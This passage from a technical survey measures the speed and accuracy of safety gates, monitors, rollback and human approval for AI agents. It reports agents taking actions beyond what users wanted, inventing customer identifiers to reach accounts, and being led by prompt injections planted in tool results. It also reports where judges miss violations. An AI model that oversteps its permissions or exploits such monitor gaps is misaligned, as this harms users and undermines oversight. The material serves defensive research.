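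Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had three general-purpose models from late 2025 label 324 computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model labeled 79.9% correctly. On actions from tasks like the YouTube one, where the danger depended on the state of the computer, the three models labeled only 43% to 57% correctly. When the best model served as a gate for an agent on 45 such tasks, the number that the agent completed unsafely fell from 17 to 15. Newer models may do better.

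Several models can also debate an action before they reach a verdict. This takes several model calls per decision.

All these judges can only flag or block, which is not enough for a moving car. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a filter called ReGuard that replaces a risky action with a safer one. For each action, it estimates how close the agent will later come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from then on. In symbols, the value of a situation is

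V = max over policies of (min over future times t of ℓ(t)),

where ℓ is the remaining margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. If the estimate after the proposed action is positive, the action passes. Otherwise ReGuard substitutes its own action. This is a safety filter with a learned function in place of a computed one, so it has no proof of safety. The training also needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action.

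A shopping task shows why looking ahead helps. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. An unguarded agent removed several cheap items first and ended with $118.98 in the cart. Each removal lowered the total, so a judge that considered one action at a time would have had no grounds to block any of them. ReGuard removed five items that brought the total down to $40.94. It stayed within the budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o.

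When ReGuard steered a simulated car by itself, 77.3% of the drives reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. The rate of safe arrival was 85.2% for a filter with access to the car's exact state and 39.5% for the best general-purpose model. ReGuard was overconfident, recognising only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail to save the car.

### How long judges take

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed six systems on a simulated household robot. The table gives the mean time each system added per episode of a safe task, excluding time spent on the robot's own planning and the simulator.

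| System | How it decides | Time per safe episode |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | One call to a fine-tuned model per check | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts the rules to each scene | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | Several models debate the instruction | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s |

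RoboGuard and RoboSafe are also rule-based, but their calls to a language model make them far slower than AgentSpec. MADRA checks the instruction before the robot starts, so the user waits nearly ten seconds for the first movement, while RoboSafe spreads its delay over the robot's actions.

Times from different papers are harder to compare. The judge in *StepGuard* generates 195.5 tokens per check, two and a half times as many as the judge tested by Chen and colleagues, but takes 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.57 for theirs. The model, hardware and serving software can affect the time more than the length of the answer does.

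### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap screen on every action and a slower judge only on the doubtful ones. If the screen takes c₁, the judge takes c₂, and the screen passes on a share p of the actions, the expected time per action is

c₁ + p · c₂.

If a classifier takes 0.04 seconds (c₁) and sends 10% of actions (p) to a judge that takes 1.57 seconds (c₂), the average check takes 0.04 + 0.157 = 0.197 seconds, about an eighth of the time the judge would take alone. The actions sent to the judge still wait 1.61 seconds. Running the classifier first saves time on average only if c₁ is less than (1 − p) · c₂.

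The same formula works for compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade at Anthropic that screens conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. The screen uses about a third as much compute as the judge and passes on about 10% of the traffic. The cascade therefore uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the judge on all traffic, and the screen accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than its predecessor, but much of that saving came from other changes, since the updated judge alone used three times less.

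The screen used most of the compute, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe and also combined a probe with the judge. The new system used less than a fortieth of the original's compute and flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use two thresholds on a probe's score to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Requests scoring at or below the lower threshold pass, those at or above the upper threshold count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. When the probe sent 8% of requests to the language model, this cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. A cascade with about a fiftieth of the language model's cost also made fewer errors than that model. By the formula, the cheaper cascade can have sent only about 2% of requests to the language model,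 if requests were of similar length. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

Fixed rules can also be the screen. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without the judge checking. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a language model that answers yes or no with one token. If it decides to block the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning in writing. The model reads the same text in both rounds except for the final instruction, so the second round can reuse almost all of the computation from the first.

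OpenAI uses a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, to screen which actions need review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to a separate reviewing agent, which refused 7. If each review took 5 seconds, the average delay would be 0.36 seconds per action. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. It never examines actions inside the sandbox, so the sandbox has to keep those harmless.

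Screening actions with a classifier before sending them to a language model saves little time if the classifier is almost as slow as the model. *Parallax* (2026) measured a median of 1.95 seconds for the classifier and 2.09 seconds for the language model. At those speeds, the classifier saves time only if it settles more than 93% of the actions it checks without the language model. The classifier was slow because its software took time to start, and *Parallax* gives 10 to 50 milliseconds as a typical time for such a classifier.

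A fast screen can also be too inaccurate. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a cascade that looked for pop-ups covering web pages. When the screen passed only half of the pages to the next stage, it discarded about a third of the pages with pop-ups. To keep nearly all of the pages with pop-ups, it had to pass on almost every page.

### Misses and false blocks

A miss lets a violating action through, and a false block stops a compliant one. The two rounds of Anthropic's judge make different mistakes:

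| Test set | One-token answer only | With written reasoning for flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning round removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the quick answer caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 examples, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

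Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures from different tests. The judge blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. On a synthetic test set, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the developers gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The article doesn't give a false-block rate for either test.

Ray, whose theorem on enforceable rules assumed perfect answers, also works out the best possible trade-off for imperfect ones. Suppose a judge gives each email a low, medium or high score for private information, with these results:

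| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Medium | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Low | 5% | 75% | 0.07 |

The best rule blocks the scores with the highest ratio first. Blocking only high scores gives 30% misses and 5% false blocks. Blocking medium scores as well gives 5% misses and 25% false blocks. For rates in between, the gate can block a random fraction of the emails with medium scores. To reduce misses to 1%, it must also block four fifths of the emails with low scores, which raises false blocks to 25% + 0.8 × 75% = 85%.

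These points lie on the miss and false-block frontier, which gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule based on the same information can do better. A wrapper that only reprocesses the scores therefore can't improve on these points, but a slower judge that rereads the email can, because the email contains more information than its score.

Extra information can hurt a real judge's performance, although an ideal judge could ignore it. Anthropic found that its judge performed worse when it could also read the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls, so the developers removed both from its input.

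A second judge can also provide information. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and falsely block 5% of compliant actions, and the gate blocks an action if either judge objects. The gate misses 1% of violations if the judges' misses are independent, but still misses 10% if both judges overlook the same violations. It falsely blocks between 5% and 10% of compliant actions, depending on how much the judges' false alarms overlap.

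### Misses over a whole episode

If a judge misses a share β of violations, and an agent makes H independent attempts to break a rule, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

If a judge misses 1% of violations and an agent attempts 100, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If instead each of the 100 actions has only a 1% chance of being a violation, that chance falls to about 1%. The risk therefore depends as much on how often the agent attempts violations as on how often the judge misses them.

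The formula makes the strong assumption that misses are independent. A judge that wrongly concludes that the user consented to one deletion will probably make the same mistake about the next. In the extreme case, the judge misses either all 100 attempts or none, so the chance of at least one miss stays at 1%. The formula fits better when the attempts differ.

### Certificates from calibration

Developers can choose the judge's threshold so that the miss rate has a proven limit. Suppose they have 19 emails that break the rule and set the threshold at the lowest score among them, so the gate blocks all 19. If the next violating email comes from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance that the new one scores below the threshold and gets through is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%.

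This method is called conformal calibration. With n violating examples, the developers may choose a threshold that misses k of them if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the permitted miss rate.

The method works with any judge, but a poor judge gets a threshold so low that the gate also blocks most compliant actions. The limit holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a gate that misses more than the limit allows.

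To keep the risk for an episode of H steps at or below δ, Ray calibrates each step to a miss rate of δ/H. Even if the misses are not independent, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is H · δ/H = δ.

The certificate requires many calibration examples. To keep the risk at 5% over 100 steps, the miss rate per step can be at most 0.05%. Even if the gate blocks all n calibration examples, the lowest miss rate they can certify is 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 1,999. Anthropic's 52 real examples could at best certify a miss rate of 1/53, or 1.9%, per action.

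When there are too few examples, the method can only certify a rule that blocks everything. That rule never misses a violation, but it also prevents the agent from doing anything. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations, with one decision per episode. At δ = 0.05, the certified rule for every judge blocked everything.

The sample size alone explains this result. Ray used half of the examples for calibration, which left 17 or 18 violations, and 1/19 is 5.3%, so even a flawless judge would have failed. At δ = 0.10, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant instructions.

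Calibration on whole episodes needs fewer examples, because each episode counts as one example however many steps it has. For a 5% risk, 19 episodes can be enough if the gate would have stopped every violation in them. But future episodes must resemble the recorded ones from beginning to end. Ray's reruns with a gate in place showed that blocks can change what the agent does next. Calibration on benign data doesn't carry over to adversarial inputs, because those inputs don't come from the same source as the examples.

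## What blocked actions cost in retries and unfinished tasks

The delay per check doesn't reliably predict how long a task takes. When a gate blocks a payment, the assistant usually tries something else, and each new attempt takes another full step. It may also give up or run out of steps before the invoice is paid. Blocking therefore changes N, the number of steps in the formula N(a + c), and some of these steps make no progress on the task.

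### Time per safe completion

The safe success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task without breaking a rule. For n episodes it is

(1/n) · Σ Rᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ),

where Rᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the task in episode i, and Vᵢ is 1 if it broke a rule on the way. Otherwise they are 0.

Time per safe completion is the average time per episode divided by the fraction of episodes that end in a safe completion. If that fraction is one half, each safe completion takes two episodes on average, so the measure includes the time spent on failed episodes.

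The numbers in this example are invented. The payments assistant takes 5 seconds per step, and two gates differ in speed and in how much explanation they return.

| | No gate | Quick gate, bare refusal | Slow gate, refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per check | None | 0.05 s | 1.5 s |
| Steps per episode | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| Time per episode | 100 s | 131 s | 143 s |
| Safe success rate | 60% | 50% | 75% |
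| Time per safe completion | 167 s | 263 s | 191 s |

The quick gate's checks take 1.3 seconds per episode, but its time per safe completion is 96 seconds longer than with no gate. The slow gate's checks take 33 seconds per episode, but its time per safe completion is shorter than the quick gate's because, in this example, the reasons it gives help the assistant find a permitted action.

The measure counts all failures equally, whether an assistant gives up on an invoice or sends the money to a criminal, so an evaluation also needs to report the rate of harmful episodes.

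### The "verifier tax"

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured safe success in 2,970 episodes. Their agents handled airline bookings and retail orders for a simulated customer. They used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs:

- The model acts directly, without a check.
- The same model plans, acts and then verifies each action before it takes effect. The verifier applies general criteria.
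- The verifier also receives the airline's or shop's rules.

If the verifier rejects an action, the model can revise it. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepts the last proposal anyway, so this verifier can't always block the actions it rejects.

The verifier intercepted 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in the retail tasks. But the safe success rate was below 5% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, design and task type, and 5.3% in the twelfth. The two designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the direct design.

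These results don't show that the verifier made the agents fail. Acting directly, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% to 23% of tasks, but none safely. In the retail tasks, the main problem was invented identifiers. One customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. Even with the rules in the verifier's prompt, almost every retail task the model completed contained a violation, so the 94% probably leaves out most of the invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues propose a stricter check that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't obtained from an earlier tool result.

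Retries don't account for most of the extra tokens either. The designs with a verifier use tokens to plan and verify even when nothing goes wrong, and the next proposal was accepted after over 95% of the rejections.

Dividing tokens by safe completions gives a mixed picture for GLM-4-9B. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Tasks | Design | Tokens per episode | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion |
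|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Direct | 58,300 | 1 of 150 | 8.7 million |
| Airline | General verifier | 130,200 | 8 of 150 | 2.4 million |
| Airline | Verifier with rules | 128,700 | 7 of 150 | 2.8 million |
| Retail | Direct | 52,900 | 9 of 345 | 2.0 million |
| Retail | General verifier | 114,300 | 15 of 345 | 2.6 million |
| Retail | Verifier with rules | 107,700 | 10 of 345 | 3.7 million |

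In the airline tasks, the verifier more than doubled the tokens used per episode but cut the tokens used per safe completion by about two thirds. There were so few safe completions that different outcomes in a few episodes could reverse that reduction.

Recovery, meaning task success after a block, ranged from nearly zero to 21% in the study. The near-zero figure, for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, is based on three rejections. The 21% is close to the agents' success rate in episodes where nothing went wrong, which was only 21.3%. They completed 18.7% of episodes with a rejection but no tool error, and 7.7% of those with both. A rejection alone was therefore associated with a small drop in success, although harder tasks may also lead to more rejections.

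The rule that accepted the last proposal after three rejections hardly affected the results. It applied in 28 episodes, only one of which succeeded. In those episodes, the verifier gave the same reason for all three rejections, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

### What agents do after a refusal

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based gate on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks with five Qwen models. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% when it refused actions without giving a reason. When refusals included the violated rule and a hint, the agents completed 70.9%, which was not a statistically significant loss compared with no gate. With these hints, the gate's effect on completion ranged from a gain of 4.4 percentage points for the second-smallest model to a loss of 6.5 points for the largest.

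Giving reasons for refusals also reduced repeated attempts. One small model made about 1.9 attempts per forbidden action when it received no reasons, compared with 1.4 when it did. Across all five models, agents given reasons later carried out 9.1% of refused actions properly, for example after getting the customer's consent, up from 5.5% without reasons. The share is low partly because some refused actions should never be carried out.

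A program can sometimes correct a refused call itself. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. For 88 of them, their software found an alternative and proved that it was permitted, in a median of 2 milliseconds. They ran this only on recorded refusals, so its effect on task success is unknown.

Other results are more favourable to gates. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), task completion stayed between 34% and 38% with and without checks on tool calls, and none of 31 revised plans switched to a different unsafe call. In the simulated negotiations of *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), the agent recovered from a block and reached a valid agreement in 42 of 50 episodes. A seller can often fix a rejected offer by naming another price, whereas an agent that doesn't know a customer's identity has to persuade the customer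 to provide it.

Designers can also limit the time an agent wastes on blocked actions by capping blocks or retries. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. The system in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permanently blocks the call and alerts a person once the agent has used up its retries. Both systems avoid the forced acceptance in the verifier-tax study.

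### Reruns with a gate in place

Ray measured how much gates hinder an agent under attack. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, worked on AgentDojo tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in the tool results. Ray ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates, both of which used a language model as the judge.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
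|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Heavy | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The heavy gate's reduction in successful attacks is statistically significant across the task groups, but the light gate's is not. With the heavy gate, 41 fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed about 70 fewer tasks. About 57 of those 70 were office tasks, in which no attack succeeded even without a gate. Using the heavy gate only for the banking, travel and messaging tasks would have prevented the same 41 attacks, and the agent would have completed only about 13 fewer tasks.

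The heavy gate lowered the safe success rate, if that means the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task and no attack succeeded. The rate was at least 20.7% (25.4% − 4.7%) without a gate and at most 18.0% with the heavy gate. The gate may still be worthwhile, because a successful attack on a bank account can do far more damage than an unfinished task.

### Why records without a gate are not enough

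Measuring retries and unfinished tasks requires running the agent with the gate active. Recording the agent once and calculating which calls the gate would have blocked takes less work, but the recording doesn't show what the agent would have done after a block.

Ray proves that this can make the cost of a gate impossible to calculate. In one example, two assistants each make at most two proposals, and a judge gives every proposal the same score. Each assistant's first proposal breaks a rule half the time. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always compliant. If the gate blocks it, assistant A's second proposal is compliant, but assistant B's breaks a rule half the time.

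Without a gate, the two assistants produce identical records, so no analysis of those records can tell them apart. To prevent every violation, a gate has to block the first proposal from each assistant, and half of those blocks are false. The gate can allow A's second proposal but must block B's second proposal, which adds an average of half a false block per episode. A therefore averages 0.5 false blocks per episode, and B averages 1.

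The one exception is a gate that ends the episode at its first block, because the record up to that point shows exactly what would have happened. *SafeMCP* (2026) uses recorded runs to score these gates and live runs to test gates that let the agent continue. Ending the episode makes a gate easy to test but prevents the agent from recovering.

In a second set of reruns, Ray compared the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. For the heavy gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the light gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can steer the agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some of these cases may be due to chance, however, because even without a gate, the number of successful attacks on these tasks fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second.

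### Soteria: verify a plan first

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to give the agent a way forward before anything blocks it. Their system, Soteria, works as follows:

1. A language model translates the written policy into formal rules, and people check and correct them. This took a few hours for each set of tasks.
2. For each request, the agent writes a plan with branches, partly from a library of standard procedures that Soteria has already verified.
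3. A program verifier checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a check fails, the agent revises the plan, up to eight times.
4. While the agent works, a gate tests every call against the rules. The agent also sees a list of the steps that remain, which shortens as results arrive.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight booking, and the agent's plan checks when the customer booked but not whether any of the flights have departed. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool. If the plan includes the departure check but the agent skips it, the gate blocks the cancellation, and the list shows the missing step.

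If the verifier hasn't approved the whole plan, Soteria uses the best partly verified version, and the gate still works. On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria broke none of the formal rules and averaged 1.7 times the safe success rate of the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the safe success rate in retail tasks rose from 46.5% to 90.4%.

Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer sends a message. With Claude Opus 4.6, the median planning time in the airline tasks was 2.67 seconds per message, compared with 1.56 seconds for carrying out the plan. One message in a hundred needed 7.84 seconds or more of planning. The gate adds very little time. Steps took about 1 second with it, compared with 2.5 seconds without it, because it stopped mistakes that would have taken more model calls to fix.

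He and colleagues don't compare Soteria's time per task with that of the alternatives, but dividing the cost per task by the safe success rate gives the cost per safe completion. Each row shows the alternative with the highest safe success rate.

| Model and tasks | Safe success, Soteria | Safe success, best alternative | Cost per safe completion, Soteria | Cost per safe completion, best alternative |
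|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 90.4% | 46.5% | $0.71 | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 88.0% | 56.0% | $0.90 | $0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 30.0% | $0.19 | $0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 56.1% | 31.6% | $0.35 | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 60.0% | 50.0% | $0.21 | $0.06 |

The benefits of planning outweigh its overhead in two of these five cases. Planning is most attractive when a single request starts a long task, because the agent then needs only one plan.

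### How far Soteria answers the earlier studies

Soteria shows that an agent can have a high safe success rate even with a strict gate. Some of its rules also require a value to come from an earlier look-up, which addresses the problem of invented identifiers in the verifier-tax study.

The verified plan explains only part of the improvement. In the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the safe success rate was 44% with an unverified plan and no gate. Verification raised this to 46%, the library of procedures to 50% and the gate to 60%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the gate alone raised the rate from 38% to 62%. The experiment has no version with Soteria's gate but no plan, so it can't separate the effects of recovery guidance and the gate.

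The closest comparison to Soteria is AgentSpec, which blocks calls without offering a plan. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and at most three plan revisions, Soteria averaged 50.8% safe success and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper also doesn't report how often agents recover from a block. Some of the gain comes from having a plan at all. Without one, Claude Opus 4.6 often looked up everything it needed for a retail task and then handed the customer to a human. A plan that names the next action prevents this even if the gate never blocks anything.

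The absence of violations is also less informative than the success rates, because the gate enforces the same rules that the evaluation uses to count violations. He and colleagues corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. As with Agent-C, the gate can't detect a missing later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, until the end of the task. Soteria has a stricter mode that confines the agent to its verified plan, but it also blocks harmless detours, such as looking up a second booking when the customer asks about it.

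## Checks slower than the agent: parallel review, rollback and human approval

When a check takes several seconds or minutes, the agent can wait for each verdict or carry on before it arrives. The check is a gate if the agent waits, and only a monitor if the agent carries on and its actions take effect immediately.

### Waiting or running ahead

If the agent takes time a for a step and then waits for a check that takes time c, each step takes a + c in total. If the agent prepares its next action while the check examines the last one, each step takes only the larger of a and c. The GPT-5.5 agent takes 3.75 seconds per step, and the check that gives reasons takes 1.57 seconds. A 200-step task would therefore take nearly 18 minutes if the agent waits for each check and 12.5 minutes if the checks run in parallel.

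A ten-second check would still determine how long each step takes, because this agent never gets more than one step ahead. Each step would take 10 seconds instead of 13.75.

An agent that never waits can get much further ahead. If it makes r actions per second, then between a violation and the alarm it takes about

r · c

more actions. At 5 actions per second and with a 2-second check, that is ten more. If each action is a €100 payment, €1,100 leaves the account, because the payment that broke the rule has gone through as well. The GPT-5.5 agent acts only once every 3.75 seconds, so with the 1.57-second check it takes 0.42 more actions on average. The alarm usually arrives before its next action, but still too late to prevent the violation itself.

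A firm bound on the exposure must include the worst-case check time plus the time to halt the agent. Designers can also limit the exposure directly by pausing the agent whenever a set number of actions are awaiting verdicts. With a limit of three actions and a cap of €100 per payment, at most €300 can leave the account between a violation and the alarm, provided the check catches the violation.

### Running actions in a copy

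Rollback lets the agent run ahead without exposing the real environment:

1. The system makes an isolated copy of the environment, such as the project's files.
2. The agent's action runs in the copy, and the agent continues working there with the result.
3. Meanwhile, the check examines the action and its effects.
4. If the action passes, the system commits it, meaning that it applies the changes to the real environment. If not, it discards the copy, along with everything the agent has since built on that action.

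Copying can be quick even when the environment is large. A copy-on-write system stores only what the agent changes and reads everything else from the original.

Running an action in a copy of the environment first gives the real environment the same guarantee as a gate, since no change reaches it before passing the check. The guarantee holds only if every effect of the action stays inside the copy until the commit. The real environment must also stay the same until then, or the verdict may be out of date. Violations that the check misses still get through.

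Running a command in a copy of the environment lets the agent read the output and build on it before the check's verdict, whereas a monitor that holds actions back makes the agent wait. The check can also examine which files the command changed instead of predicting the changes from the command's text.

The task isn't finished until the last verdict arrives. One reviewer that takes ten seconds per action needs more than 33 minutes to check 200 actions, although the GPT-5.5 agent finishes its work in 12.5 minutes. With enough reviewers working at once, the last verdict would come about ten seconds after the last action. A rejection wastes more time when the agent is further ahead. If the agent is four steps past the rejected action, it loses those four steps too.

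### Speculative execution

Two recent systems use copies or reversible actions to make agents faster. Neither is a safety check, but they show how much time an agent can save by running ahead.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) pairs a slow, authoritative process with a fast one that guesses its answer. While the agent waits for a real response, such as the result of a web search, a fast model predicts it. The agent works out what it would do next if the prediction were right and starts that call early. When the real response arrives, the agent determines its actual next call. If this matches the early call, the agent only has to wait for that call to finish. Otherwise it discards the early call and proceeds as usual.

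Let p be the probability that a guess leads to the correct next call, t the average time for a real call and g the average time for a guess. For a long task, Ye and colleagues show that the share of time saved approaches

p/(1 + p) · t/(t + g).

The formula assumes that the guesses are independent and the delays follow exponential distributions. Even with perfect, instantaneous guesses, the saving is at most 50%. After a correct guess, the method waits for the early call to finish before guessing again, so at best it overlaps the calls in pairs. Guessing several steps ahead would raise this limit.

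In chess games between two language models, three guesses per move included the move actually played 54.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a maximum time saving of 35%, and the measured saving was 19.5%. In a simulated online shop, the fast models correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the calls that the agent needed to answer a customer. The fast models took 2 to 3 seconds and a customer types for about 30, so a correctly predicted call could finish before the customer sent the question.

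*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that run commands on a computer. In the paper's recordings, 17% of tool calls lasted a second or more, and these accounted for 97% of all tool time. The system, AOSpec, therefore concentrates on slow calls. It predicts the output of a running command so that the agent can continue, and starts likely future commands in isolated copies.

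AOSpec uses the result from a copy only if the agent issues the same command, with the same arguments, that ran in the copy, and the copy started from the current version of the files. It checks the files by comparing version numbers, so it doesn't have to search them for changes. The average saving rose from 11.8% when the agent's model took 20 milliseconds per token to 32.5% at 1 millisecond, because tools take up more of the total time when the model is faster. At 10 milliseconds, AOSpec lowered the median time per task from 229 to 204 seconds and the 99th percentile from 7,780 to 4,449 seconds. These figures come from replays of recorded runs, not live agents.

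Both systems verify only that a guess matches what the agent would have done. If the agent is about to delete the wrong folder, a correct guess makes the deletion happen sooner. A designer could run a safety check on the same kind of copy, and AOSpec's version test would prevent the system from applying an outdated verdict. Neither paper measures how much time this would save.

### Checking the effects on a model

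A safety check can also copy a model of the environment instead of the environment itself. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) uses this method to catch violations that depend on facts the agent doesn't have. In one example, a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder has the harmless name "Team Reference Sheet" but contains pay information that only the personnel department and managers may read.

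The Sentinel system keeps a graph of the organisation's people, documents and projects, with access rules attached. For each outgoing action, it makes a copy-on-write version of the graph and adds the flow of information that the action would cause. It then checks the result against seven rules, including one on whether internal data would reach an outsider. Depending on the outcome, it allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

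Sentinel also records what the agent has read. If the agent opens an internal financial report and later emails a partner company, Sentinel blocks the email because it may contain information from the report, even though neither action breaks a rule by itself.

A check took under a millisecond on a graph with about 100 nodes. The copy makes the check more accurate but not faster. It stores only the changes, so the check time depends on the number of changes and not on the size of the graph. The agent can wait for a check this short, so Wu and Gong did not need parallel checks and measured no speed-up.

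Sentinel provably makes no mistakes if the graph is complete and the rules express the policy exactly. In the paper's test, the graph contained all the relevant facts, but Sentinel still missed 37 of 304 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 296 safe runs. The paper attributes 24 of the misses and all five false alarms to gaps in the rules, for example when a user shared only part of a folder. A real company's records would probably have gaps too, so the miss rate could be higher. The method also assumes that each tool has only the effects its entry in the graph describes.

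### Actions that nobody can undo

Rollback works only until an effect leaves the copy. Ye and colleagues give deleting records and placing orders as examples of actions where running ahead can do harm, and AOSpec excludes all effects outside the file system.

| Action | Last point at which the system can discard it | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Before the commit | Restore the old version, if someone saved one |
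| Delete customer records | Before the real database executes the deletion | Restore a backup, without any later changes |
| Fill an online shopping cart | Before checkout | Return the goods |
| Transfer money | Before the bank executes it | Ask for the money back |
| Send an email | Before it leaves the outbox | Send a correction |
| Publish a password | Before the upload | Change the password, though someone may have used it |
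| Steer or brake a car | Before the wheels respond | Nothing that undoes a collision |

A refund compensates for a forbidden payment but doesn't repair the bad prefix.

Even reading can have effects outside the copy. A web search sends the search terms to another company, so an early search based on a wrong guess could reveal a customer's name. The copy therefore needs its own limits on network access.

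### One check at the release point

Many of an agent's steps have no effect outside its protected environment until the end, so some systems check the agent's work only when that work is about to leave the environment. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a small language model that reads the agent's whole record just before the agent replies to the user. If the model classifies the record as unsafe, the system withholds the reply.

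The developers chose this point because a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would add up. Most agent frameworks also let outside software inspect the final reply, but their support for other checkpoints varies. A model that reads the whole record can also catch patterns that aren't visible in any single call.

The paper emphasizes that the model produces its first token in under a second, but the 4-billion-parameter version writes 377 to 493 tokens on average, at about 0.02 seconds each, so a complete judgment takes roughly 8 to 10 seconds. Judging each of 200 tool calls this way would add about half an hour, while a check that outputs only a safe/unsafe label in 0.15 seconds, like the quick check on the GPT-5.5 agent, would add 30 seconds. If both timings held on the same hardware, running the label-only check on every call would take less time than one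 long judgment at the end for tasks with fewer than about 50 calls.

| Test set | Unsafe replies without a check | Unsafe replies with the 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| AgentHazard, theft of hidden instructions | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench, selected cases | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

These results cover only harm that the final reply can still cause, such as leaking hidden instructions. The developers left out many CIK-Bench attacks because the damage happened earlier, through tool calls. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger at step 12, withholding its reply at step 200 doesn't undo the leak and may hide it from the user. In the ClawSafety tests, a reply counts as unsafe if it indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action, but withholding the reply would not reverse a real transfer.

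A release-point check can protect against such actions if they too must pass through it. For example, the agent's emails could collect in an outbox and its code changes in a separate branch until a check approves them together. The agent would then get no replies to those emails until they were released.

### Human approval

Human approval is usually the slowest check in common use. If a task has 200 steps and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 100 minutes. At 5 seconds per step, the agent's own work takes under 17 minutes, so approval makes the task seven times as long. Preparing the next action in parallel would save only those 17 minutes. The example also assumes that the person responds immediately. If they are at lunch when a request arrives, the agent may wait an hour for one decision.

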